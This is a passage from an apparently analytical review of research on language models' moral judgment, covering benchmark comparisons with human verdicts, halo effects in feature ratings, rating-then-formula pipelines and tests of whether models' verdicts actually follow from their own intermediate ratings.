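Ordinary people have a β of 0 by definition, so a model with a β of 0.33 would beat their response about 58% of the time, and a model with a β of −0.35 would beat it about 41% of the time.

The first experiment used 12 stories from published datasets. For the second, the researchers took 12 stories from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o rewrite them to remove morally loaded language and mix the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. They also added professional philosophers to the comparison. The table gives β where it differed significantly from 0 and a dash otherwise.

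| | Published stories: finding | Published stories: weighting | New stories: finding | New stories: weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | +0.28 | – | – |
| o1 | +0.24 | +0.25 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | – | −0.14 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | +0.18 | −0.35 | −0.34 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | – | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Philosophers | not tested | not tested | – | – |

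No model kept its advantage on the new stories, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from better than people to clearly worse. The weakness was specific to picking out and weighing what mattered. No model differed significantly from people on these stories in giving reasons and drawing a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard test stories overstate models' moral competence, because the author of such a story has already removed everything irrelevant. The author also does part of the rating by choosing a word like "steal".

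The study can't confirm that explanation, though it is plausible, because untidiness wasn't the only thing that changed. The models could not have seen the new stories in training, and different people wrote the human responses. The researchers also picked the best of several human responses to each story, so the coefficients don't compare models with typical people. Readers judged whole written answers, so style may have affected their judgments. The philosophers did no better than anyone else on any of the five counts, either because their training doesn't help with this task or because lay readers don't reward what it adds. All six models are now several generations old.

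A fixed list of features tells a model what to look for, but the model still has to find it in the text. For example, if a prompt asks about a carer's intent, the model has to search two pages about the ward and the weather for the sentence that shows whose purse she thought it was.

### The same verdict on different grounds

A model can reach the same verdicts as people but on different grounds. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected new verdicts from people and models on 500 short cases from ETHICS, a widely used benchmark of moral judgments. For three of the benchmark's five parts, they also collected the grounds for each verdict, chosen from a fixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88.3% to 88.9% of the cases. The annotators agreed with one another at about the same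 rate, 88.1%.

The models agreed less with people about why an act was wrong. For everyday wrongdoing, both could choose any of ten principles, including harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect. Harm made up 41.3% of the principles people chose and 34.7% of those the three models chose. Respect made up 18.4% of people's choices and 25.7% of the models'. People chose honesty and promise-keeping more often than the models did, so the models sometimes attributed a wrong to rudeness when people attributed it to broken trust.

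The gap was wider for duties and excuses. In one case, somebody asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." Every annotator and model rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant, presumably because people in stolen cars also owe the toll, while all the models marked it as morally wrong. The same difference appeared throughout this part of the benchmark, where people's most common reason was "irrelevant" (37.9%) and the three models' was "morally wrong" (57.0%).

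The models seem to have let the worst fact in the story decide their answer to whatever question they were asked. A model that rated excuses this way would correctly give the excuse in the stolen car case a low rating, but for the wrong reason. It would also give a low rating to a thief whose excuse for not paying a toll is that the booth has closed down, even though that excuse is good.

On everyday wrongdoing, models differed from people in their choice of moral principles only a little more than people differed from each other. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two raters by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. If one rater picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and honesty, the overlap is 1/3. The average overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. Two of the three leading models overlapped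 with each other by 0.69, so averaging over several models would do little to restore a principle that people care about and models tend to leave out.

A model can match human verdicts well without matching the grounds humans choose. Claude and Gemini agreed with human verdicts almost equally often, but Gemini's choice of grounds was considerably further from the human pattern than Claude's. These findings are based on five annotators with a broadly Central European background, and on the grounds the models stated, which may not be what produced their verdicts.

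### Whether a harm rating restates the verdict

If a model condemns an act first and then rates its harm to fit, the harm rating adds no information. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) collected relevant ratings from several open models. The models read short stories about cruelty, cheating and impurity, including one about a man who eats his dog after a car kills it. They rated, on a five-point scale, how strongly they agreed that each act was wrong, deserved punishment, caused harm and had bad consequences. Each question had its own prompt, so a model could not copy one rating from another. The researchers averaged the wrongness and punishment ratings into a condemnation score, and the harm and consequences ratings into a harm score.

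They also asked about "intention", but the statement was "I would engage in this behavior", which measures the model's stated willingness to do the same thing rather than what the person in the story meant to do.

Harm and condemnation scores rose together in every family of models. This would happen if the models were just restating their verdicts as harm ratings, but also if they were rating harm carefully, because harmful acts are wrong more often than harmless ones. To come closer to separating these explanations, the researchers steered the models towards disgust, either by telling them to feel it or by adding a direction to their internal activity. Condemnation rose, and its correlation with harm stayed positive. Disgust doesn't change what happened to anyone in the story, so if harm ratings also rose, they were probably following condemnation, whereas unchanged ratings would mean the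 two are at least partly separate. The correlation can't show whether harm ratings rose, because adding the same amount to every harm score would leave it unchanged, and the planned comparisons tested the effect of disgust only on condemnation.

Stories in which the levels of harm and wrongness differ would be more informative. The father who hurts his daughter while pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot should get a higher rating for harm than for wrongness. A failed poisoning should get a higher rating for wrongness than for harm, provided that the question is about the harm that actually occurred. A model that rates harm as low in the first story and high in the second is rating wrongness instead.

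### Halo effects and separate calls

A harm rating that depends on the verdict is one form of the halo effect. A bad overall impression of the carer could raise the ratings for harm, intent and unfairness together.

This matters even if no single rating becomes less accurate, because a weighted sum relies on errors partly cancelling out. Suppose the errors in the four ratings all have a standard deviation of σ, and the errors in any two ratings have a correlation of ρ. The carer's weights are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Their squares sum to 0.26, and the variance of the error in the score is

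σ² × (0.26 + 0.74ρ)

Suppose σ is 2 points and perfect ratings would give a score of 6.7, which is 1.7 above the threshold. The score's standard error is 1.02 points if the errors are independent and 1.59 if their correlation is 0.5. With normally distributed errors, that correlation raises the chance of wrongly clearing the carer from about 5% to about 14%.

A halo also makes corrections incomplete. If the same bad impression inflated the carer's ratings for intent, harm and unfairness, changing the intent rating from 9 to 3 leaves the other two inflated.

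The usual remedy is to ask about each feature in a separate call, so that the model's context never includes its other ratings. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) made this the default in its software for scoring text with language models. In Sunkavalli's study of essay grading, separate calls halved the halo effect.

Separate calls seem to do much less for accuracy. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive language models score chemistry answers, essays, dialogues and chatbot replies, with about 5,000 judgments per model. Each model scored the material once with a separate call for every criterion and once with the whole list in a single call. The researchers compared the models with a cheaper kind of system that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text, and their main conclusions were the same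 either way. With both methods, the automated judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven datasets with graded scales. When one of the cheaper systems was most confident in a wrong answer, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time with separate calls and 96.8% of the time with the whole list. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. Using the whole list cut the cost by roughly 45% for two of the three models.

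These results are compatible with Sunkavalli's, because Rao and Callison-Burch measured accuracy, not the halo itself. In an essay, good grammar usually goes with good vocabulary, so an overall impression predicts either fairly well, and removing its influence improves accuracy little. In moral cases, features often diverge, as when a well-meant act does terrible harm. A halo should reduce accuracy in such cases, although neither study used moral cases. Separate calls can't fully remove the halo, because each call still includes whatever made the bad impression.

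### Testing a set of ratings

Correlations between features are a first check on whether the ratings are distinct. Chen and colleagues used an early severity prompt that asked at once for severity, how reversible the harm was, how unevenly it fell and what type it was. They abandoned it partly because the other ratings largely tracked severity. Severity may have influenced the model's other ratings (a halo effect), or the features may have been related in the posts themselves, since lasting damage tends to be serious. In the final version, severity had a correlation of only 0.22 with the presence of a vulnerable person, so those two features carry different information.

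Cases with built-in conflicts are a harder test. For *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch assembled 100 chatbot conversations with such conflicts, for instance a reply that is factually wrong but reads naturally. A judge that relies on overall quality must misrate either accuracy or naturalness. On four graded qualities, Gemini 3 Flash gave exactly the reference rating 38% to 58% of the time and came within one step of it 85% to 93% of the time. One step on a five-point scale corresponds to 2.5 points out of 10, so if all four of the carer's ratings were one step too high or too low, her score would move by 2.5, which is more than her margin. The model was also uneven within a single feature, catching 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. A language model wrote both the conversations and the reference ratings, so these figures illustrate the method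 better than they measure agreement with people.

Reliability is easy to measure by running the same prompt again. In Chen and colleagues' study, three runs gave identical severity ratings for 98 of the 135 dilemmas and differed by one point on the rest. The same model was less consistent in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of judges, where two runs agreed on 71 of 82 judgments. But a repeatable rating may still be wrong. Chen and colleagues' three runs gave the same result for vulnerability on 126 of the 135 dilemmas, yet people rejected the model's labels for vulnerability more often than for any other feature.

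Testing sensitivity to wording requires changes that shouldn't affect the answer. Tak and colleagues asked every moral question twice, once with the answers running from agree to disagree and once in reverse. This precaution is worthwhile because, in one of their gambling tasks, a small model mostly followed the order of the options. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch normally shuffle the answer options. When they stopped, exact agreement fell by 0.4 and 4.3 percentage points for two models and rose by 4.6 for a third, though some of that is chance because they ran each setting only once. Exact agreement varied much more between models, at 60.4%, 51.0% and 19.4% under the same settings, so a prompt that works for one model needs testing again on another.

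A tester can also reword the story without changing its facts. If "took the money" becomes "helped herself to the money", the intent rating should not change. The tester can then change only one fact. If the purse belongs to a healthy colleague instead of a confused patient, the vulnerability rating should drop sharply, but the intent rating should stay the same, because it concerns what the carer knew and wanted. If all four ratings drop together, they reflect a single overall impression of the story.

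## Whether rating first makes verdicts more accurate

Researchers usually test whether rating features makes verdicts more accurate by using the *direct verdict*, which a model gives as soon as it has read the case, as a baseline. They have compared it with two alternatives. In one, the model answers questions about moral features and then combines its answers into a verdict itself. In the other, a formula combines the model's ratings into a verdict.

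The results are mixed. Adding moral questions to the prompt made some models slightly more accurate and GPT-4 much less accurate. Formulas applied to the ratings have done better, especially at predicting how divided people are about a case. But researchers fitted most of these formulas to human judgments, an advantage the direct verdicts did not have.

### Moral questions in the prompt

In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) collected 148 short cases about breaking a rule. The rules forbade jumping a queue (66 cases), interfering with someone else's property (54) and cannonballing into the pool at a children's camp (28). Dozens of Americans had judged each case. For example, most would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar skip a queue, but not a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours.

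The researchers tested a prompt called MoralCoT, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It has the model consider what the rule is for, whether breaking it here would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose. Each answer stays in the prompt, and the last question is whether breaking the rule is OK. MoralCoT is only loosely a rating step, since the answers are in words, not numbers.

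With InstructGPT, an early relative of ChatGPT, MoralCoT raised accuracy from 64.4% to 66.1%. This gain is two or three cases out of 148, smaller than the variation between four wordings of the prompt. The F1 score, averaged over "yes" and "no" verdicts, rose much more, from 53.9 to 64.5.

The two measures diverge because MoralCoT changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. People allowed an exception in 58 of the 148 cases. Without MoralCoT's extra questions, InstructGPT answered "no" in almost every case, and the published error rates imply that it recognised only about 6 of the 58 exceptions. With them, it recognised about 24, but it also allowed about 17 exceptions that people rejected, up from about 1. MoralCoT therefore introduced almost as many mistakes as it corrected.

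The intermediate answers were often poor. InstructGPT was right 40% of the time about whether an act fitted the purpose of the rule, compared with 37% for guessing. When asked to analyse who gained and who lost, it left out 39% of the people affected, such as those who would wait longer because someone jumped the queue.

A second early result, from the 2022 workshop paper *MoCa* by Nie, Amdekar and colleagues, looked better. The researchers had language models label stories with factors from psychology experiments, such as whether the agent knew what might happen. When they used these labels to guide the models, agreement with people rose from 56–60% to 69.7–72%. The stories covered causal as well as moral questions, so the gain for moral verdicts alone is unclear.

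*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the longer paper, used a stricter measure with three possible outcomes: yes, no and ambiguous. A story counted as ambiguous if between 40% and 60% of people said "yes". GPT-4 did best on the 62 moral stories, with 41.9% agreement, but 29 of those stories were ambiguous, so a model that always answered "not sure" would have scored 46.8%. Because the two papers used different measures, their percentages are not comparable. The main text of *MoCa* doesn't report whether the labels improved verdicts.

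An automatic prompt search found that the sentence "James is a consequentialist" raised one GPT-3.5 model's agreement on 62 moral stories from 32.3% to 40.4%. The sentence contains no information about any story. If it can add eight points, an improvement after adding feature labels doesn't prove that the features were responsible. With so few stories, each percentage also has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

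### Three pipelines for the rule-breaking cases

Kwon and colleagues (2024) returned to the 148 rule-breaking cases with a March 2023 version of GPT-4. In each of their three pipelines, GPT-4 rated the features and something else produced the verdict.

In the first, GPT-4 read all the cases about one rule and listed the most important features for judging them. For the property cases, one feature was whether anyone was threatening Hank's son. GPT-4 then chose a format for each feature (yes or no, a scale from −50 to 50, or any number) and rated every case in a separate conversation. Finally, the researchers fitted a linear regression, a weighted sum of the ratings whose weights make its predictions as close as possible to the human judgments.

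The second pipeline took its features from psychological studies of the same rules. For the pool, GPT-4 rated whether the splash would ruin the children's art, whether the noise would distract them, how much the jump helped someone else and how badly the child needed to jump. A regression again combined the ratings. The third pipeline used the same features but replaced the regression with a formula from psychology where one existed. None existed for the pool, so the pool cases still used the regression.

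The table compares the pipelines with GPT-4 on its own. *Mean absolute error* is the average gap between the predicted share of people who would say "yes" and the actual share, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | What combines the features | Accuracy | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct verdict | nothing | 84.3% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4, automatic chain of thought | GPT-4 | 79.6% | 0.33 |
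| GPT-4, MoralCoT | GPT-4 | 72.1% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4's features and ratings | regression | 83.3% | 0.10 |
| Psychologists' features, GPT-4's ratings | regression | 84.1% | 0.10 |
| Psychologists' features, GPT-4's ratings | psychological formula | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| Psychologists' features, people's ratings | psychological formula | 88.1% | 0.08 |

MoralCoT, which had slightly helped InstructGPT, lowered GPT-4's score by twelve points. Formulas that used GPT-4's ratings did about as well as its direct verdicts, so poor ratings probably don't explain all of the drop. GPT-4 may have made mistakes when it combined its answers to MoralCoT's questions, though the ratings used in the formulas also came from more specific questions.

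The pipelines were no more accurate than the direct verdict, and even the apparent tie is uncertain. The formulas' scores of 83.33%, 84.13% and 88.1% match 105, 106 and 111 correct answers out of 126, but don't match any whole number out of 148. The scores for direct GPT-4 and MoralCoT do fit 148 cases with four wordings each. Kwon and colleagues may have scored the formulas on fewer cases than the direct verdicts, or averaged the formulas' results differently.

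Accuracy rose by four points when people supplied the ratings instead of GPT-4, so GPT-4's rating errors had lowered accuracy. But nearly 12% of verdicts were still wrong with human ratings. A better rater could not remove those mistakes, because they must come from the list of features, the formula or noise in the human judgments.

In a second experiment, the formula won clearly. Its cases were all versions of the story about the fishing community and the powerful new hook. One person's hook does little harm, but if everyone who is interested used one, the fish could die out. The formula is

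P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

where U(0) is how well the community does if nobody uses the hook, U(n) is how well it does if all n interested people use it, τ sets how much the difference matters, and β shifts every prediction up or down. GPT-4 supplied the two values of U. The formula then matched the majority in every case, with a mean absolute error of 0.13. GPT-4's direct verdicts ignored how many people were interested and were right half the time, with an error of 0.44.

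The verdict in this story depends on a calculation that GPT-4 didn't make unless asked. It judged most of the other rule-breaking cases correctly without help, so a rating step had fewer errors to correct. The benefit of rating first may therefore depend on how often a model overlooks the relevant feature, and newer models may do so less often.

Some structure in the prompt can make newer models more accurate. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of six OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-5, on 100 moral scenarios. Average accuracy was 53.8% when the models answered freely and 60.8% when they worked through four set steps, from identifying the key issue to reaching a judgment.

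The gain disappeared when the researchers made the models apply a single ethical theory throughout. Accuracy was then 53.4% with the steps and 54.0% without them. MoralCoT also follows one theory, contractualism, which judges an act by what the people affected could agree to. This might partly explain why it failed with GPT-4, but it can't be the whole reason, because imposing a theory only cancelled the gain in the 2026 study, whereas MoralCoT made GPT-4 much worse. The four steps also don't include rating anything, so the study is stronger evidence for structured reasoning in general than for rating features.

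### How graded error can fall while accuracy stands still

In Kwon and colleagues' main comparison, the large improvement was in mean absolute error, which fell from 0.29 to about 0.10. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and actual splits, whereas accuracy measures only whether a prediction falls on the same side of 50% as the majority.

The table below uses four of Jin and colleagues' cases and three made-up predictors. The human column is the share of people who said breaking the rule was OK.

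| Case | People | Yes or no | Softened yes or no | Graded prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller with three hours to spare jumps a queue | 0.05 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Small child's quiet cannonball makes a big splash near the art | 0.32 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Child cannonballs to escape a bee | 0.70 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Diabetic who needs sugar jumps a queue | 0.88 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| **Accuracy** | | 100% | 100% | 100% |
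| **Mean absolute error** | | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

All three predictors get every verdict right. The yes-or-no predictor still has the largest error because it treats the case of the child with the bee as unanimous, although 30% of people disagreed. The softened predictor gives the same answers but replaces each "yes" with 0.79 and each "no" with 0.19, the average shares of people who answered "yes" in the two kinds of case. This removes almost half the error without rating any features.

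Much of GPT-4's error was probably of this kind. Jin and colleagues also report cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Their baseline that always answers "no" has a cross-entropy of 0.70, close to the 0.69 (ln 2) for a constant prediction of 50%. This suggests that they treated the baseline as predicting about 50% for every case.

The baseline's mean absolute error was 0.258, so the human shares were on average about 0.258 away from an even split. A model that got every verdict right, and was completely certain each time, would then have an error of

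0.5 − 0.258 = 0.242

Direct GPT-4 had an error of 0.29. Its cross-entropy of 3.92 suggests that its answers were close to certain. If they were, most of that error would have remained even with perfect accuracy. Always predicting 50% also gave a smaller error than GPT-4's, although that prediction contains no information about any case.

Reasoning before answering seems to make models more overconfident. MoralCoT left InstructGPT's mean absolute error at 0.38 but raised its cross-entropy from 1.59 to 3.20, which suggests that the model became more certain, including when it was wrong. The method of measurement can also make models look certain. Nie and colleagues got the same answer every time they asked chat models the same question ten times, so they recorded one answer per story and gave it a probability of 1.

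The value of the lower error depends on the use. The pipelines were no better at putting cases on the right side of the threshold, so they offer no advantage to a program that only has to allow or block requests. The lower error does help when a program has to identify contested cases and pass them to a person, since an error of 0.10 is much better than 0.29 for that purpose.

### Checking a reported doubling

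*Morality is Contextual* (2025) reports that its system, COMETH, is much more accurate than direct verdicts. Its developers prepared 300 short scenarios, 50 about each of six acts, including euthanasia, stealing and lying out of self-interest. They asked 101 people, mostly French or Spanish, to answer "blame", "neutral" or "support" for 50 scenarios each, which gave about 17 answers per scenario.

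For each act, COMETH first groups the scenarios that divided people in similar ways. A language model then names five features typical of each group and marks which features each scenario has. In the scenario where a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn, the features include "armed attacker" and "late at night". A fitted formula uses the features to predict which group a scenario belongs to, and the most common answer in that group becomes the verdict. The prompts forbid moral terms, so the features are facts about the situation rather than ratings of harm or intent.

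The main text reports that COMETH agreed with the majority about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for direct verdicts from the same three language models. The appendix, however, gives higher rates for direct verdicts, with an average of 44% over all models and prompts and a range of 44% to 46% for the largest model, Qwen3-Next-80B.

Invalid answers probably explain the difference. According to the appendix, the models failed to answer with one of the three permitted words 14% of the time on average, which matches the gap between 44 and 30. The higher rates also seem to count invalid answers as correct. With one prompt, the small model Llama 8B gave no valid answer to any euthanasia scenario, but its listed agreement on euthanasia is 100%.

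The lower figure is therefore the better estimate of how often the models gave a usable answer that matched the majority. But part of the doubling then comes from models that didn't follow the answer format, which has little to do with moral judgment. Qwen always used a permitted word, so its results allow a cleaner comparison. These are its averages over all prompts:

| Act | Direct verdict | COMETH |
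|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| All acts | 45% | 59% |

Qwen's agreement rose by 14 points, a substantial gain but less than a doubling. COMETH was worse than the direct verdict on three of the six acts. The improvement came from the other three: killing to protect, stealing and euthanasia. The direct verdicts on euthanasia disagreed with the majority 85% of the time. If people mostly gave one answer about euthanasia and Qwen mostly gave another, a system could close much of that gap by learning the usual human answer for the act, without using any details of the scenario.

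The choice of features also mattered. When the developers replaced Qwen's features with the ones they had used to write the scenarios, agreement was 94% on illegal protest but only 44% on killing to protect. Average agreement over the six acts was 59% with either set.

### What fitted formulas learn from people

COMETH's weights and Kwon and colleagues' regressions were both fitted to human judgments of the cases under study, while the direct prompts contained no such judgments. When a fitted formula is more accurate than a direct prompt, the improvement may come from the ratings, the human data, or both, and neither comparison separates their effects.

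COMETH also tested its features without the step that learns how much weight to give each one. Agreement fell to an average of 27%, below both the 30% for direct verdicts and the 33% expected from picking one of three answers at random. Listing features alone did not improve verdicts, and the gain depended on fitting the weights to human answers.

A formula should also be tested on cases that played no part in fitting it. COMETH fits the weights 25 times for each act, each time testing them on two scenarios left out of the fitting. But the groups and the features apparently came from all 50 scenarios, so the language model had access to each test scenario's group when it named the features. Some features are also very narrow. Those for stealing include "toys from peers" and "fruit from stall", which might each fit only one or two scenarios. A feature like that can identify a test case instead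 of describing what matters about it morally.

The main text of Kwon and colleagues' paper describes fitting the regressions to human judgments but no held-out cases. If the same cases served for fitting and testing, the reported errors are too low. With n cases and k features, ratings consisting of random numbers would explain on average k/(n − 1) of the variation in the cases used for fitting. For the 28 pool cases and the four main features from psychology, that is

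4 / 27 ≈ 15%

Overfitting that explains 15% of the variation reduces the typical error by only about 8%, so it could not have cut the error from 0.29 to 0.10. A longer list of features, such as one that GPT-4 writes for itself, would allow more overfitting.

The psychological formulas also have this problem. Psychologists developed them to explain how people judge queue-jumping and property damage, and MoralExceptQA, Jin and colleagues' set of 148 cases, draws on the same research. Choosing a formula that already fits people's judgments of such cases is another way of learning from those judgments.

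A fairer control would give the direct verdict the same human data. Suppose s is the model's direct score for a case, for instance its stated percentage chance that people would say "yes". Researchers could recalibrate it with

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bs)))

They would fit a and b on some cases and measure the error on the rest. If the ratings formula has separate weights for each rule, the direct score should have a separate a and b for each rule too. This is a more flexible version of the softened yes-or-no predictor in the table above. It can correct overconfidence and a general tendency to say "no", but fitting it adds no information about harm, need or any other feature.

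The researchers could then add the feature ratings to the recalibrated score and check whether the error on held-out cases falls further. If it does, the ratings contain information that the direct verdict lacks. If it doesn't, the improvement over the raw verdict came from the human data, and the ratings didn't make the verdicts more accurate. They might still be useful because people can inspect and edit them.

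The test should include current models, because both their direct verdicts and their ratings have probably improved since 2023. GPT-4's direct verdicts already matched the pipelines' accuracy in Kwon and colleagues' main comparison. A stronger model may make even fewer errors for a formula to correct, but it may also supply better ratings.

An even harder test would hold out an entire rule, for example by fitting a formula to the queue and property cases and testing it on the pool cases. Kwon and colleagues used different features and a separate formula for each kind of rule. They leave open how a system would choose the right formula for a new case, a choice that isn't needed when a model gives a verdict directly.

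### Whether a sum describes models' own verdicts

The regressions assume that a verdict is roughly a weighted sum of its parts. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* tests a related assumption on ten frontier models from mid-2026. If models already judge by adding up parts, a formula that adds the same parts with similar weights will mostly reproduce their direct verdicts. Any gain in accuracy must then come from better ratings or different weights.

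The researchers repeatedly asked each model which of two people was morally better. In one round, each person had done a single act, such as returning a lost wallet, and in another, each had done two. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, for 229 acts and 160 pairs of acts. The sum of two acts' ratings explained an average of 73% of the variance in the pairs' ratings, ranging from 56% to 80% depending on the model.

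That fit is weaker evidence for addition than it seems, because almost any rule in which both acts count will correlate well with their sum, as psychologists found when they studied people's moral judgments in the 1970s. The researchers therefore compared two kinds of pairs of acts with almost identical sums. One kind combined an extreme virtue, such as rescuing a stranger from a fire, with a minor wrong, and the other combined two minor virtues.

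A model that only added up the scores of the two acts would rate these pairs equally, but all ten models preferred the person with the extreme virtue, by an average of 35 Elo points. That lead means winning about 55% of comparisons instead of 50%. The preference remained when the researchers allowed for a curved relationship between the sum and the rating. Pairs that included an act about loyalty scored about 10 points higher than their sum predicted, and pairs that included an act about care scored about 9 points lower.

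A sum is therefore most likely to mispredict these models' verdicts in close cases. Features of a single act may combine differently from separate acts, because intent and harm can change each other's meaning. Intent and causation interact this way when people judge punishment.

The researchers also gave 25 people ten of the comparisons. When one pair had a much higher sum, people chose the same person as the models 91% of the time. When the sums were nearly equal and only one pair contained an extreme virtue, they agreed with the models 62% of the time, with a margin of error that included 50%. All ten models favoured the same person in each of those close comparisons. A formula fitted to the models' verdicts would therefore give extreme acts extra weight that many people might not give them.

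## Whether the verdict follows from the ratings

A verdict can match the model's own ratings without depending on them. If a model rates the carer's intent at 9 and then judges the theft wrong, both answers may come from a negative assessment of her that it had already made from the story.

A mismatch between ratings and verdict is more informative than a match. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a measure called schematic adherence for language models that score a text on several criteria and then give an overall score. A regression predicts the overall scores from the criterion scores, first as a weighted sum and then with squares and products added. The better fit gives R², the share of the variation in overall scores that the criterion scores account for. Earlier research cited in the paper found values from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to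 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. An R² of 0.10 means that the overall scores vary mostly for reasons the criteria don't capture. At 0.74 they largely track the criteria, but a strong halo effect could produce the same figure.

Asking a model for reasons before its verdict at least allows the reasons to influence the verdict. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) compared reasons that models gave before and after deciding whom to save in moral dilemmas. Across models, the kinds of reasons given beforehand correlated more closely with how often a model saved the larger group than the kinds given afterward did, though the researchers say that this can't establish causation. In *MoReBench* (2025), which scores reasoning about moral dilemmas against human-written criteria, models with better reasoning tended to give better final responses. The correlation was 0.47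 after a correction for length and 0.21 without it, and neither was statistically significant.

### Editing a rating

A tester can check directly whether the verdict depends on the ratings by changing one of them. If the carer's intent rating is cut from 9 to 1, her score falls from 6.7 to 4.3, so the verdict must switch to "not wrong" if it follows from the ratings.

When the model writes its ratings and verdict in one reply, the tester can change a rating, delete everything after the ratings and have the model continue from there. The new rating then looks like one the model wrote itself. If the tester instead sent the change in a user message, the model might switch its verdict just to agree with the user.

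A single switch in the verdict doesn't prove much, because a model might change its answer whenever a rating looks strange. The tester also needs edits that shouldn't change the verdict.

| Edit to the carer's ratings | Score | Verdict that follows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | wrong |
| Intent from 9 to 1 | 4.3 | not wrong |
| Intent from 9 to 5 | 5.5 | wrong |
| Harm from 4 to 0 | 5.5 | wrong |
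| Harm from 4 to 1, vulnerability from 8 to 2 | 4.6 | not wrong |

A model that ignores the ratings would answer "wrong" every time. One that softens its verdict whenever a rating falls would answer the third and fourth rows incorrectly, and one that uses only intent could still answer the last row incorrectly.

### Four tasks with a known rule

The test needs a rule that determines the correct answer after each edit, so Somov and colleagues chose four non-moral tasks that have one. They tested 12 open models with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

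In the grading task, a model reads a student's chemistry answer, marks six to eight checklist items true or false, and gives a grade equal to the number marked true. In the fact-checking task, it answers up to seven yes-or-no questions about a claim, then labels the claim supported or refuted. In the table-reading task, it writes a formal query that checks a statement against a table, then states the query's result. In the code task, it lists the value of each variable as a short program runs, then gives the program's output.

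When a model's intermediate work was right, the researchers changed it to imply a different answer (a *counterfactual* edit). When the work was wrong, they replaced it with the right version (a *correction*).

One student had explained why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. Qwen-3 8B marked seven checklist items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of the seven to false, it gave a 6, as it should. For another student, it marked four items true but gave a 6. The paper treats that 6 as following from the checklist, but by the task's own rule four true items make a 4. When the researchers then supplied the correct checklist, with two true items, the model followed it and gave a 2.

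Two measures summarise such results. For each case, let m be the intermediate work that the model writes and y its answer. Let m* be the edited work, y* the answer after the edit, and C the rule that turns work into an answer. Then:

F_ID = the share of cases where y = C(m)

F_Strong = the share of cases where y = C(m) and y* = C(m*)

F_ID (for "in-distribution") measures self-consistency, or how often the answer matches the model's own, unedited work. F_Strong requires the answer to match the work both before and after the edit, so it can't exceed F_ID. The gap between them is the share of cases in which the answer matched the model's own work but not the edited version.

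Somov and colleagues put the average gap at about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. Their averages seem to leave out the largest model, Qwen3-235B. The gaps in the table are averages of the published gaps for all 12 models, including Qwen3-235B.

| Task | F_ID | F_Strong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 0.63 | 0.46 | 18 |
| Fact-checking | 0.70 | 0.46 | 24 |
| Table reading | 0.29 | 0.22 | 7 |
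| Code | 0.46 | 0.23 | 24 |

The small gap for table reading is misleading because the models' answers seldom matched their own queries before any edit, so few matches could be broken. Edits broke about a quarter of the table-reading matches, similar to the 28% for grading. They broke 35% for fact-checking and about half for code.

On most tasks, models followed counterfactual edits more reliably than corrections. That is discouraging, since people usually override a rating because they think it is wrong. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers could make corrections only where a model had already failed, and those cases were probably harder.

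### Failed arithmetic or bypass

A model that doesn't update its answer when the checklist is edited may have used the edited checklist but miscounted, or it may have ignored the checklist and graded the student's essay directly. The second fault, *bypass*, matters more for faithfulness because a model with perfect arithmetic could still have it.

Somov and colleagues gave eight of the models a tool that applies the rule, so the models didn't have to do the arithmetic. Each model only had to copy its checklist, query or trace into a command, and the tool returned the answer. Most gaps fell below 0.03. The main exceptions were two small models on the grading task, Gemma-2 2B (0.26) and Falcon-3 3B (0.18), which had trouble writing the command correctly.

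The researchers conclude that the original gap was "largely computational", but the tool experiment can't establish that. The tool takes over the arithmetic and also removes the model's opportunity to answer from the case, and either change could close the gap. The researchers themselves interpret the code results as "active bypass".

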